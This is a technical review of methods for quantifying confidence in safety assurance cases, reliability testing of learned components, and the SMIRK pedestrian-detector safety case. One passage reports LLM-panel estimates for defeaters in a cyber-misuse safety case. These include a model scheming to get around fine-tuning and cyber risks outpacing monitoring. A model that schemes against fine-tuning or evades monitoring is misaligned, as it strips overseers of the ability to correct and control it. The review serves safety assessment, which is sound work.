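| Sum of doubts | Any; all must hold | 55% |
| Product | Independent; all must hold | 61.2% |
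| Cumulative | Each builds on the last, so that the second and third rise to 89% and 95% | 76.1% |
| Simple average | Separate parts of equal weight | 85% |
| Weighted average | Separate parts with weights of 50%, 30% and 20% | 86.5% |
| Contained | One claim covers all that the others do | 90% |
| Diverse | Independent evidence for the same claim | 99.7% |

The doubt ranges from 45% down to 0.3%, a factor of 150, depending on the assessor's opinion of how the claims are related. A developer who wants a high confidence figure therefore has a strong motive to describe the evidence as diverse.

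Independence is also the hardest of these relations to check. If an assessor is 49% confident in each of two claims, the rule for diverse evidence gives 74%, but the correct figure could be anywhere from 49%, if they cover the same ground, to 98%, if they cover entirely different ground. Bloomfield and Rushby remark that there is more room for such errors when confidence is low. This is true in percentage points, but the error can be larger relative to the remaining doubt when confidence is high. In the example of testing and code analysis, doubt is 0.5% if the methods are independent and 5% if one adds nothing to the other, so wrongly assuming independence understates the doubt tenfold. At 49% confidence, the same mistake understates it by about half. Safety cases for critical systems deal in small doubts, so they are the most exposed to this error.

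### Bayesian networks, belief functions and subjective logic

A Bayesian network is a diagram that lets the assessor model dependence directly. Each node stands for something uncertain, and an arrow from one node to another means that the probability of the second depends on the first. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example from software testing, engineers work from one specification to write both the program and the test oracle, which is whatever decides if the program's answer to a test is right. An error in the specification is therefore likely to cause errors in both.

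They assume that the specification is correct with probability 99%. If it is, the program is correct with probability 99% and the oracle with probability 95%. If it is not, these fall to 50% and 2%. A correct program always passes when the oracle is correct and passes half the time when it is not. A faulty program passes 5% of the time with a correct oracle and 30% of the time with a bad one. Before any tests, the program is correct with probability 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.5, or 98.5%. Adding up the combinations shows that a correct program passes with probability 97.3% and a faulty one with probability 14.1%. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a program which passes is correct is:

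(0.985 × 0.973) / (0.985 × 0.973 + 0.015 × 0.141) = 99.8%

Bloomfield and Rushby print 98.53%, 33.07% and 99.49% for the last three results, but these figures do not follow from the probabilities they list. Most readers would notice such an error in a product of three numbers, but few would find it in a network. They admit that they chose their inputs arbitrarily, and they value the network mainly for "what if" questions. For example, making sure first that the specification is easy to test would improve the oracle and, on their assumptions, roughly halve the chance that a faulty program passes. For a pedestrian detector, the labels on the test images serve as the oracle, and a network could include the tendency of labellers and detector to overlook the same people.

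No software can derive such a network from a safety case, because the diagram of an argument does not show how its claims depend on each other. Bloomfield and Rushby would build these networks by hand, and only for steps with complicated dependencies.

Dempster-Shafer theory deals with ignorance. An assessor using ordinary probability who gives a claim 70% must give its negation 30%, even if she has no evidence against the claim. Dempster-Shafer theory lets her leave part of her belief uncommitted. Ayoub and colleagues applied it to a claim that a hazard has a probability below one in a million, with two items of evidence:

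| Evidence | For | Against | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Test results | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Dempster's rule multiplies every entry in one row by every entry in the other. Pairs in which both items favour the claim, or one favours it and the other is uncommitted, add up to 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66. The corresponding pairs against the claim add up to 0.09, and 0.06 stays uncommitted. The remaining 0.19 comes from pairs in which one item is for the claim and the other against. The rule discards these and divides the rest by 0.81, which gives 0.815 for, 0.111 against and 0.074 uncommitted. Belief in the claim is 0.815, and its plausibility, which is everything not committed against it, is 0.889. The discarded 0.19 should concern a safety engineer, since a conflict between an analysis and a test needs investigating. Researchers have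 proposed many replacements for the rule but have not settled on one.

Subjective logic is a related method that ties uncommitted belief to the amount of evidence. In Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, r observations in favour of a claim and s against it become:

belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

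Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the next batch of images will be labelled correctly. If she has checked eight batches and found all of them correct, her belief is 0.8 and her uncertainty 0.2. If she has checked 88 and found 80 correct, her belief is 0.89, her disbelief 0.09 and her uncertainty 0.02. Under the usual practice of counting half the uncertainty in the claim's favour, both cases give a probability of 90%, even though the second estimate rests on eleven times as much evidence. Reporting only the probability would hide that difference.

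Herd and colleagues give every link in a GSN diagram an opinion of this kind as well. In their example, even complete belief in all the evidence yields a belief of only 0.86 in the top goal, because each inference adds a little uncertainty. They concede that their rules for combining evidence require independence, which real cases often violate. For instance, several measures of performance may rely on the same data set or AI model, as is normal for a learned component.

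### Counterexamples, and whether the reply meets them

In a study for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve methods. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or a relative of it, and one used weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway changed a few inputs in the inventors' published examples and looked for implausible results. They found such results for nine of the methods. The other three had no published example that they could reproduce or adapt.

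In one group of counterexamples, good evidence hides bad. Graydon and Holloway applied Ayoub and colleagues' method, which averages over hazards, to 21 hazards. With good evidence for every hazard, belief in the safety claim was 0.801. When they replaced the evidence for one hazard with strongly contrary evidence, belief fell only to 0.765, which is still acceptable under the method.

Another group exploits the arbitrary way in which engineers count hazards. If they merge nineteen of the well-controlled hazards into one, nothing about the system or the evidence changes, but the bad hazard is now one of three and belief drops to 0.555. (Graydon and Holloway print 0.079, apparently because they still divided by 21.)

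Other counterexamples concern single methods. A Bayesian network gave 89.5% confidence that a system was safe when its users were 85% sure that the list of hazards was complete. When Graydon and Holloway cut that 85% to 0.1%, confidence in safety was still 86.4%. A second network handled the frequency and severity of failures separately, so its result was the same whether a system's worst failures were its rarest or its most common. A third method scored a hazard log by questionnaire. One question was whether there was information on staff competence, so a long and well-documented record of incompetence for two engineers would have given the log a very high score.

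Graydon and Holloway also found hardly any evidence that the methods work. One team compared its method with the judgements of 31 master's students, but used the same data to set the method's parameters. Another asked 21 safety experts, after a presentation, whether its approach would make assessments more accurate. Thirteen agreed and eight were neutral, but the survey measured only their opinions, not the accuracy of any assessments.

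Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the counterexamples do not affect their method because they calculate confidence only after the argument has passed the logical test. No assessor would mark a claim as true when the evidence points strongly against it, or accept a list of hazards that she almost wholly distrusts, so neither case would reach the calculation. For the incomplete list, their rule also gives sensible results without the logical test. If confidence in the handling of the known hazards is 90%, then 85% confidence in the sideclaim that the list is complete gives 76.5% overall, and 0.1% confidence in it gives 0.09%.

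This answer works well for extreme cases but less well for moderate ones. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident about twenty hazards and 60% confident about the twenty-first, which she marks as true after some hesitation. The top figure, their average, is 93.3%. Bloomfield and Rushby present the calculation as a way to expose claims that are only weakly true, but she would have to look at the individual numbers to find this one.

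They call the criticism about counting hazards contrived, since partitions usually follow natural divisions. Their own formula provides a better defence. If the weights reflect risk, splitting one large hazard into ten small ones divides its weight among them, and the average stays the same.

Graydon and Holloway proposed three tests for methods that put a number on confidence in an argument: whether different people get similar results from the same argument, whether different acceptable arguments for the same system get similar results, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby report none of these tests for their method. Avoiding known counterexamples does not show that conclusions given 90% confidence are true nine times out of ten.

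Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), who work mainly at the Norwegian assurance company DNV, prefer to avoid numbers. In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, they mark each claim as true, false or uncertain. A claim counts as true only if the evidence is ample and consistent, its interpretation is uncontroversial, and its source and method are trustworthy. Their example is a learned component that looks for cracks in photographs. It matched human experts on a set of test images, but experts might find more cracks when they inspect a structure in person. The claim that the component is as good as a physical inspection therefore stays uncertain until someone settles that doubt.

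In their logic, a failed sideclaim makes the upper claim uncertain rather than false. They mention that counting ignorance as 50% would turn this into a probability, but they advise against it because the result would look more precise than the knowledge behind it. Under their scheme, a weak claim cannot disappear into an average, but one uncertain claim is enough to leave the whole case undecided, and the scheme does not show which of several uncertain claims matters most.

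### Where the numbers come from, and how long they take

Every rule needs inputs, and for many claims in a safety case the only source is someone's judgement. Barrett and colleagues tried to make such judgements reproducible with a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. Their experts were 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model from 2024, told to play roles such as economist or policy analyst. The panel went through up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of the estimates fell below ten percentage points. For the final figure, they gave more weight to experts whose answers had changed little between rounds.

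As a check, the panel first answered 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. Its probabilities were better calibrated than those of the site's human forecasters, meaning they more closely matched how often the events happened. The panel then estimated how likely various defeaters in the cyber-misuse case were to be correct. It gave 71% to the objection that cyber risks may outpace monitoring, 67% to the objection that developers have reasons to avoid a shutdown, and 19% to the possibility that the model schemes to get around fine-tuning. The standard deviations were between four and seven percentage points.

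Those small deviations are weak evidence that the estimates are accurate. Fifty copies of one model share the same training and blind spots, and the summaries between rounds push them towards agreement. A stronger model would probably forecast better, but its copies would be no more independent. The Metaculus questions also had known answers, whereas nobody has yet checked estimates about defeaters against what happened. Even so, the lowest estimate for any defeater was 19%, far above the 0.7% doubt that the 99.3% target leaves for each part, although Barrett and colleagues expect further work on the case to remove or reduce most of the defeaters.

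In a survey of practitioners, extra effort was a main reason for not using quantitative confidence methods. In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) estimated the effort three of these methods would take for an argument of about 350 nodes, close to the average size of six published cases. One of the three is their own method, Certus, in which assessors describe their belief in words from "reject" to "certain" and write rules for combining them.

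| Method | Decisions, average case | Hours, average case | Hours, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certus | 390 | 13 | 270 |
| Bayesian network | 480 | 14 | 18 |
| Dempster-Shafer | 735 | 26 | 34 |

The average case assumes that software supplies sensible defaults and that only one step in five needs careful thought. In the worst case for Certus, the assessor writes a rule for every combination of its nine levels of belief.

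Diemert and Weber chose the time per decision by intuition, allowing five minutes to judge an item of evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about an inference. With 132 items of evidence, the five-minute guess accounts for 11 of the 13 hours for Certus. Five minutes may be enough to confirm that somebody signed a document, but not to judge whether simulated images resemble rural roads. At half an hour per item, the evidence alone would take 66 hours. The Dempster-Shafer method comes out slowest largely because it requires two judgements per item and the model allows five minutes for each, though the second may take only a moment. The table therefore supports the modest conclusion that the arithmetic takes a manageable amount of time and most of the time goes to judging the evidence, which a careful reviewer has to do anyway.

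### What the numbers are good for

SRI's *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, a set of slides about a software tool for Assurance 2.0, rules out using probabilistic doubt for overall decisions but recommends it for tracking the strong and weak parts of an argument and for comparing arguments. Comparison is the safer use, because an assessor who is consistently too generous may still rank two arguments correctly.

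Barrett and colleagues use the numbers to decide which defeater to investigate first. In the cyberattack fragment, refuting the objection that attacks may go unnoticed would raise confidence in the main claim from 17% to 25%. Refuting the objection that the company may not switch the model off would raise it only to 20% and take more work. Neither 17% nor 25% means much by itself, but the comparison gives the team a reason to investigate the monitoring objection first.

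Numbers also help when systems differ in criticality. Bloomfield and Rushby want sound logic for every system but would accept weaker evidence where less is at stake. A developer choosing between another month of testing and an independent analysis can estimate how much confidence each would add, and can see when further work on a low-risk function is no longer worthwhile.

Confidence in the argument also affects the estimate of risk itself. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for this, in which P is the probability that the argument is correct:

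overall risk = P × (risk if the argument is correct) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is not)

Buhl and colleagues' limit on catastrophic events is one in ten million per year. An assessor might be 95% confident in the argument that a system meets this limit, but think the chance would be one in a thousand if the argument were wrong. The overall risk would then be about one in 20,000, or about 500 times the limit. Raising her confidence to 99% would reduce the risk to about one in 100,000. Making the limit ten times stricter, with her confidence still at 95%, would barely change the risk.

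## What failure-free testing can prove

Most of the confidence figures so far began as somebody's judgement. Testing can supply one by calculation. Suppose a system fails on each use with probability p, and engineers run n independent tests. It passes them all with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p, the engineers need enough tests that a system right at the limit would pass them all at most one time in twenty:

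(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so n is about 3/p. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails at most once in ten thousand uses therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the number of tests rises to about 46,000.

Supporting the pedestrian detector's 7% limit takes only 42 detections in a row. However, a detector that really misses 5% of pedestrians, and so meets the claim, would detect all 42 only 12% of the time. Failure-free tests therefore suit systems that are much better than the claim made for them. Engineers can plan to allow one failure, but the test then needs more trials, with n rising to about 4.7/p.

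For a system that runs continuously, testing is measured in hours instead of number of tests. Showing that a system meets a limit of one failure in a billion hours takes about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. American guidance for civil aircraft sets this limit for catastrophic failures. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that even this limit leaves about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

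### The classic arguments about very high reliability

Littlewood and Strigini ask what an observer with no other information should expect from a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. On their assumptions, the chance that it runs for another t hours is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. To be 99% sure that it will, the observer would need to have seen 99,000 failure-free hours.

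Littlewood and Strigini then look for other evidence that could fill the gap. Developers can fix each fault as it appears, but the frequent faults appear first, so later fixes improve reliability less. After 40 failures in one command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. A good record with a development method also proves little. If all n previous products met their targets, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 92% after ten successes. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that even if developers achieved ultra-high reliability, they would not know it until the product had been in use for a very long time.

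Butler and Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing one copy would wait over a million years on average to see a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

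They also argued against relying on redundancy. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program and the system uses the majority answer. Each version fails on one input in a million and handles one input a second. If the versions fail independently, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. If they all fail on the same inputs, it fails about once in 280 hours, as a single version would. Experiments cannot settle which is true, because showing that two versions almost never fail together takes as much testing as showing that the whole system almost never fails.

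Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to the problem after twenty years. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the doubt was now about the test equipment and the means of deciding whether each answer is right. They also objected to readers who claimed they had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence engineers can collect about it.

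### What prior evidence saves, and what it costs

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, for example from analysing its code. Bayesian inference can combine this knowledge with the test results, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and few people could defend all of those probabilities. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few beliefs, then uses the probabilities that fit those beliefs and are worst for the safety claim.

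Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that a small program has no faults at all, and will say nothing about the other 10%. The claim is that it fails less than once in 10,000 uses. In the worst case, the whole 10% belongs to programs just over that limit, since these break the claim and are still hard to catch. After n clean tests, her confidence is:

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9999ⁿ)

This reaches 95% after about 7,500 tests, a quarter of the 30,000 needed before. If she had been only 50% sure that the program was faultless, she would need 29,400 tests, almost as many as before. If she had been 95% sure, she would need none. Prior belief therefore greatly reduces the number of tests only for people who were nearly convinced at the start, and their case must depend mostly on the argument for that belief.

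In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) derive the worst case for predictions about future use. By their formula, after any number of failure-free tests, an engineer with the same 90% belief can be at least 97% sure that the same number of further tests will all pass, whereas Littlewood and Strigini's uninformed observer could be only 50% sure.

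A single failure removes this advantage. It proves that the program has a fault, so the 90% no longer counts. Because the engineer has said nothing to exclude the possibility that the program is almost totally unreliable, the guaranteed confidence drops to zero. To avoid this, she must also state beliefs about imperfect programs, and if those beliefs are vague, she needs many more tests. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, the aim is 99% confidence that the next 46 uses will succeed. An engineer who considers all failure probabilities equally likely needs 4,602 tests without a failure. If she states only the chances which that same distribution gives to three broad ranges, she needs 46,861. With some choices of range, no number of later successes can make up for one failure.

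This limits the method's value for learned components. The belief that a component is faultless saves the most testing, but nobody believes this of a pedestrian detector. That belief is more plausible for a short conventional program that checks the detector's output.

### Four assumptions under strain

The 3/p figure holds only if the tests match real operating conditions, the results are independent, each result is judged correctly, and the system doesn't change. All four assumptions are hard to meet for any software, and learned components make them harder.

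Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that engineers could not predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. A conventional program at least has a specification that indicates which inputs matter, but for a learned pedestrian detector, any change in clothing, weather or camera might matter. If the test set lacks a type of pedestrian who makes up one encounter in 1,000, the detector could miss all of them. It would then fail in one encounter in 1,000, ten times a limit of one in 10,000, however many tests it had passed.

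Images from a video are not independent. At ten images a second, a pedestrian who is in view for five seconds appears in 50 of them, so 30,000 images may contain only 600 encounters. If the detector tends to succeed or fail for a whole encounter, the test supports a limit of about one in 200, not one in 10,000. Salako and Zhao (2022) warn in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that ignoring even the slightest correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to seriously misplaced confidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that if the prior evidence is weak, a cautious assessor's confidence can fall as the run of successes gets longer. A very long run may be a sign that each result largely repeats the one before, in which case the run carries little information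 about the failure rate.

Each result from a pedestrian detector is checked against a label, and labellers tend to overlook the same pedestrians as the network. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, a test set of 30,000 contains about 30 wrong labels, any of which may hide a miss. The labels' error rate therefore has to be lower than the claimed failure rate, which is very demanding when that rate is one in 10,000.

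Finally, developers change the system. After fixing a conventional program, a cautious engineer can keep the earlier failure in the count and assume that the fix made no difference. Salako and Muhammad describe this as more conservative than starting a new count. For a retrained network, even this assumption may be too optimistic, because retraining can make the network worse on inputs it used to handle.

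### Estimating reliability cell by cell

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, replace one long random test with many local ones. They divide the possible inputs into small cells and estimate two probabilities for each cell: that the next input in real use will fall there (u), and that the network will misclassify an input from there (f). The overall failure probability is:

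u₁f₁ + u₂f₂ + … + uₘfₘ

Each cell is smaller than the shortest distance between two examples with different labels, so one correct label should apply to the whole cell. The density of the collected data gives an estimate of u, and sampling inputs inside the cell and counting the errors gives an estimate of f.

In their simplest example, Dong and colleagues use points in a square as inputs and divide the square into 62,500 cells. Images have too many dimensions to divide this way, so they compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers to estimate how common similar images are, then test small alterations of a sample of real images. They use MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. For each, they compare ordinary training with adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to fool it.

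| Network | Error on test set | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| MNIST, ordinary training | 2.35% | 0.05% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 2.12% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.28% | 9.7% |

The fourth row shows the method's value, because small alterations to the photographs caused many errors that the usual test had missed. The other rows are less reassuring. If the data represent real use, as the method assumes, then the error on the test set already estimates the same failure probability, and an estimate fifty times lower needs explaining. One possible reason is that the samples for the image networks seem to include images from the training set. Another is that in cells with no labelled example, the method takes the network's majority answer as correct, so a region where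 the network is consistently wrong counts as a success. Dong and colleagues admit that treating the majority answer as correct is a strong assumption.

For the points in a square, the paper gives an upper limit of 0.4899% at 97.5% confidence, but its formula, applied to the variance it lists, gives about 0.88%. The printed limit would be right only if the listed figure were a standard deviation rather than a variance.

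Dong and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated underwater vehicle, a wheeled robot that reads traffic signs, and a hospital tool that predicts the severity of COVID-19 in cancer patients. The best check of the method was on the hospital tool, where the estimate agreed with the result of 100,000 plain random samples, although the tool is a decision tree with only 11 inputs. On the robot, adversarial training reduced average precision in the test from 0.99 to 0.80, and the estimates indicated that such a large loss of accuracy may cancel the gain in robustness. The method seems more useful for such comparisons than for supporting an absolute failure rate in a safety case.

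### Sharing a target between testing and operation

A system can also catch some of its own errors while it runs. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) shows how to count this towards a numerical target. In its invented example, a car must recognise stop signs on German roads. The probability that it misses a sign without giving a warning has to be below 0.2%, with 99.99% confidence. With 100,000 test images, the network may miss at most 148 signs. This limit is well below 200, which is 0.2% of 100,000, because 99.99% confidence requires a margin for chance in the test results.

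They then add one complication at a time and calculate the upper limit on the failure rate that the tests must establish.

| What the argument now includes | Limit for the tests |
|---|---|
| Test results alone | 0.20% |
| Use outside the intended conditions, in 0.05% of cases | 0.15% |
| A monitor that detects at least 30% of the misses | 0.21% |
| A satellite position check that detects most use abroad | 0.25% |
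| Wrong labels on 0.1% of the test images | 0.15% |

Label errors cancel the gains from the position check and the monitor, because Kläs and colleagues assume the worst case, in which every wrong label hides a missed sign. They also assume that the network always fails outside its intended conditions, since nobody can collect a representative sample of all other conditions. Unless the car detects when it is outside the intended conditions, the claimed failure probability therefore can't be lower than the probability of being outside them. If the car spends 0.05% of its time outside them undetected, no amount of testing can justify a target failure probability of 0.01%.

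The 30% for the monitor comes from a test in which it caught 85 of about 200 misses. At a target of one in 10,000, the same test set would contain only about ten misses, too few to show that the monitor works. Kläs and colleagues recommend software that recognises unfamiliar inputs as a last line of defence, but they doubt that anyone can yet justify a number for how often it works. Engineers can, however, measure how often a position check works.

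### What formal verification adds

A formal verifier tries to prove that a network gives the same answer for every input in a region, typically every image within a set distance of one example. A successful proof covers far more inputs than anyone could test, including rare ones that random sampling would probably miss.

Robustness is a narrow property. It concerns whether a network's answers are stable, not whether they are correct, and Dong and colleagues point out that a network which answers "dog" to everything is perfectly robust. A proof of robustness also covers only images close to a given one, so a proof for a pedestrian in a red coat does not cover the same pedestrian in a green one. The underlying problem is one Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993, that proofs apply to a formal description of a system and its environment rather than to the real world. This limits what can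 be proved about recognising pedestrians, because nobody has a formal description of what they look like.

Proofs are also hard to obtain. Dong and colleagues ran a verifier based on a 2018 method on one region for each of their four image networks, and it could not certify any of the regions. In three of them, sampling had put the chance of an error below one in 10¹⁸. The verifier failed on those three because its cautious approximations were too coarse to settle the question, not because it found errors. Newer tools can handle larger networks, although the National Academies still saw scale as a limit in 2025.

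A partial proof is weak statistical evidence. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and a region might allow each to change by up to a set amount. If the verifier succeeds for changes up to 99% of that amount, the proved part is 0.99⁷⁸⁴ of the region's volume, or about 0.04%. If inputs are spread evenly over the region, as Dong and colleagues assume, almost all of them fall outside the proved part.

### Why everyday methods do not scale

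Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, argue that critical systems need different methods of development and justification from everyday systems, not just more effort with the same methods. The number of tests required supports their argument. To support a claim of at most one failure in 100, a system must pass about 300 tests without a failure. If those tests take a day, supporting a claim of one in a billion would take about 27,000 years at the same rate.

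Civil aviation engineers verify software mainly through code reviews, automated code analysis and testing, with apparent success. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident to a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that software met its specification. The accidents came from mistakes in the requirements. But these engineers understand how their code works and have a specification to check it against. They have to treat a learned component as a black box, and Bloomfield and Rushby think that random testing, robustness checks and deliberate attempts to provoke failures then give very low confidence. This is too strong as a general statement, since 300 good tests do support a claimed failure rate below one in 100, but it is right for critical claims, which need far more tests.

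They again propose demanding less of the learned component, for example by adding a simple guard that checks its output. Suppose a network fails once in 1,000 inputs and a guard misses one in 100 of those failures. Together they fail once in 100,000 inputs. Testing the whole system to that level would take 300,000 clean tests. Testing the parts separately would take 3,000 for the network and 300 for the guard, but this works only if the guard is as good on the network's failures as on other inputs. Checking that requires about 300 real failures of the network, which take about 300,000 inputs to collect, so testing the parts separately saves nothing. The engineers need a reason other than test results to believe that the network and guard fail independently, such as the different physical causes that make a radar and a camera fail.

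## Published safety cases for learned components

Tests alone cannot support a claim of a very low failure rate for a learned component, so its safety case also needs evidence about how engineers specified it, chose its data and built it into the larger system. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes one way to collect this evidence. The method, from the University of York, is mainly for components that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before deployment. Each of its six stages ends with an argument pattern, which is a GSN diagram with gaps for the details of a particular system.

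| Stage | Claim to support | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component meets the safety requirements allocated to it in its operating conditions. | Descriptions of the system, the component and the conditions |
| 2. Safety requirements | Measurable requirements on the model preserve the intent of the allocated ones. | Expert reviews or simulations |
| 3. Data | The data are good enough to build and check such a model. | Data requirements, a log of how the team produced the data, and checks on the result |
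| 4. Learning | The team developed the model in a suitable way. | A log of design decisions and the developers' own test results |
| 5. Verification | The model meets each requirement on inputs that its developers have not seen. | Independent tests or proofs |
| 6. Deployment | The component still meets its requirements inside the system and in use. | Tests of the whole system, a log of expected errors, and monitoring |

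In Stage 1, engineers decide how much of the system's safety depends on the component. They can set less demanding requirements for it if a radar or a human operator will catch some of its errors. The pattern assumes that the requirements allocated to the component are correct, and the safety case for the whole system has to justify that assumption.

Stage 2 turns a requirement such as "identify pedestrians near the crossing" into measurable limits. A simple error count is rarely enough, because misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is more dangerous than misreading it as 30 mph.

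In Stage 3, the data must be relevant to the operating conditions, complete, accurate and balanced. The number of combinations that complete data must cover grows quickly. For a component that recognises 43 types of road sign, Hawkins and colleagues consider seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. Accuracy depends on the labels. They cite a study of eye disease in which a model's errors fell by 30% when the same three specialists decided each label together instead of by majority vote.

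The engineers divide the data into three sets. Developers train the model on one and use another to compare candidate models in Stage 4. A separate team keeps the third set hidden from the developers and uses it in Stage 5 to try to make the chosen model fail. This team should be more independent if the model is more critical. Every safety requirement needs at least one test or proof.

Stage 6 covers the assumptions behind all this work. For example, a car whose pedestrian detector works only in daylight should measure the light and return control to the driver when it gets too dark. In another of the method's examples, a detector is right in 80% of images, and the car compensates by using the majority result from several images in a row. This helps only if the errors are largely independent.

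Hawkins and colleagues specify which evidence each stage must produce but not how much. Their patterns include several claims that something, such as the data or the model's development, is "sufficient", and each team writes its own justification for that word. A team could therefore complete all six stages with weak evidence.

### SMIRK's conditions, limits and data

Borg and colleagues believe their safety case for SMIRK was the first complete application of AMLAS by people other than its inventors. They chose ideal operating conditions: a single-lane country road on a clear day, with the sun overhead, no other traffic and a top speed of 70 km/h. There is at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

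Hawkins and colleagues ask that the system's safety requirements state what risk is acceptable. SMIRK's one system safety requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, and it doesn't specify a tolerable rate of harm. The numerical limits did not come from this requirement. Hawkins and colleagues had used an accuracy of 93% to illustrate how to word a requirement, and Borg and colleagues adopted that figure for pedestrians within 80 metres. Borg and colleagues then confirmed that the network could reach 93%, but this is not evidence that 93% is safe enough.

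The simulator's catalogue offered eight human figures and five simple shapes, such as cones and cubes. Each figure took 616 routes across or along the road, at different speeds, angles and distances. The developers trained the network on three adults in office or casual clothes, with cylinders as examples of non-pedestrians, and tested it on two more adults. Engineers from a different company then verified it on a businesswoman, a boy and a male construction worker. This was a reasonably hard test, because the earlier figures included no children or construction workers.

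The verification set had 208,884 images, but they came from only 1,848 walks by three figures, plus 40 runs with shapes.

| Measure | Limit | Network alone | Network with safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

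Position errors stayed below 13 centimetres, well within the limit of 50. The network alone produced too many false detections, so SMIRK needs its safety cage. The cage contains a second network that compresses the part of the image around a detected object and tries to rebuild it. The second network rebuilds familiar things well, so if the error is large, the object is probably unfamiliar and SMIRK discards the detection.

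Borg and colleagues report that SMIRK met every requirement, but they give two different limits for the requirement in the last row. Their text allows two or more misses in at most 1% of runs, while their results use a limit of 3% and so record 2.3% as a pass. One of the two limits must be a mistake, and if 1% is correct, SMIRK did not meet that requirement.

### The construction worker

The cage reduced false detections from 330 to 23, but it raised misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927 because it discarded 2,762 correct detections. Of those, 2,546 were of the construction worker. The worker, the woman and the boy all took the same routes, so each should account for about a third of the 87,012 pedestrian images at that range. That puts the worker's miss rate at roughly 9%, above the 7% limit. The overall miss rate is within the limit because the cage rarely rejected detections of the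 woman or the boy.

Borg and colleagues examined the boy separately, as the most troublesome case, and found a miss rate of only 0.8% within 50 metres. They also required the component to detect pedestrians whatever their appearance, which is hard to reconcile with the construction worker's result. That result probably occurred because his clothes resembled nothing in the training images. The cage worked as intended, but an unfamiliar object may still be a person. SMIRK's rules make such a mistake worse, because an object the cage rejects once stays rejected for the rest of the encounter.

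Tests of the whole system did not reveal the problem. The team chose 25 pedestrian scenarios out of 2,430 possible combinations, so that every pair of conditions appeared together at least once, and repeated them with small random changes, for 50 runs in total. SMIRK began braking in every run, including four of the original scenarios with the construction worker. Even if the team had chosen all 50 runs at random, the results would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 6%.

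A scenario counted as a pass if the car began braking, even if it then hit the pedestrian, as happened in two of the original 25 scenarios. In one, the car slowed from 11 to 3 metres per second before impact. In the other, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which approached at 16 metres per second and hit her at 15.99. A car that brakes fully for about a second should lose several metres per second, so the short distance does not explain this result. Someone should have investigated whether the brakes responded in time.

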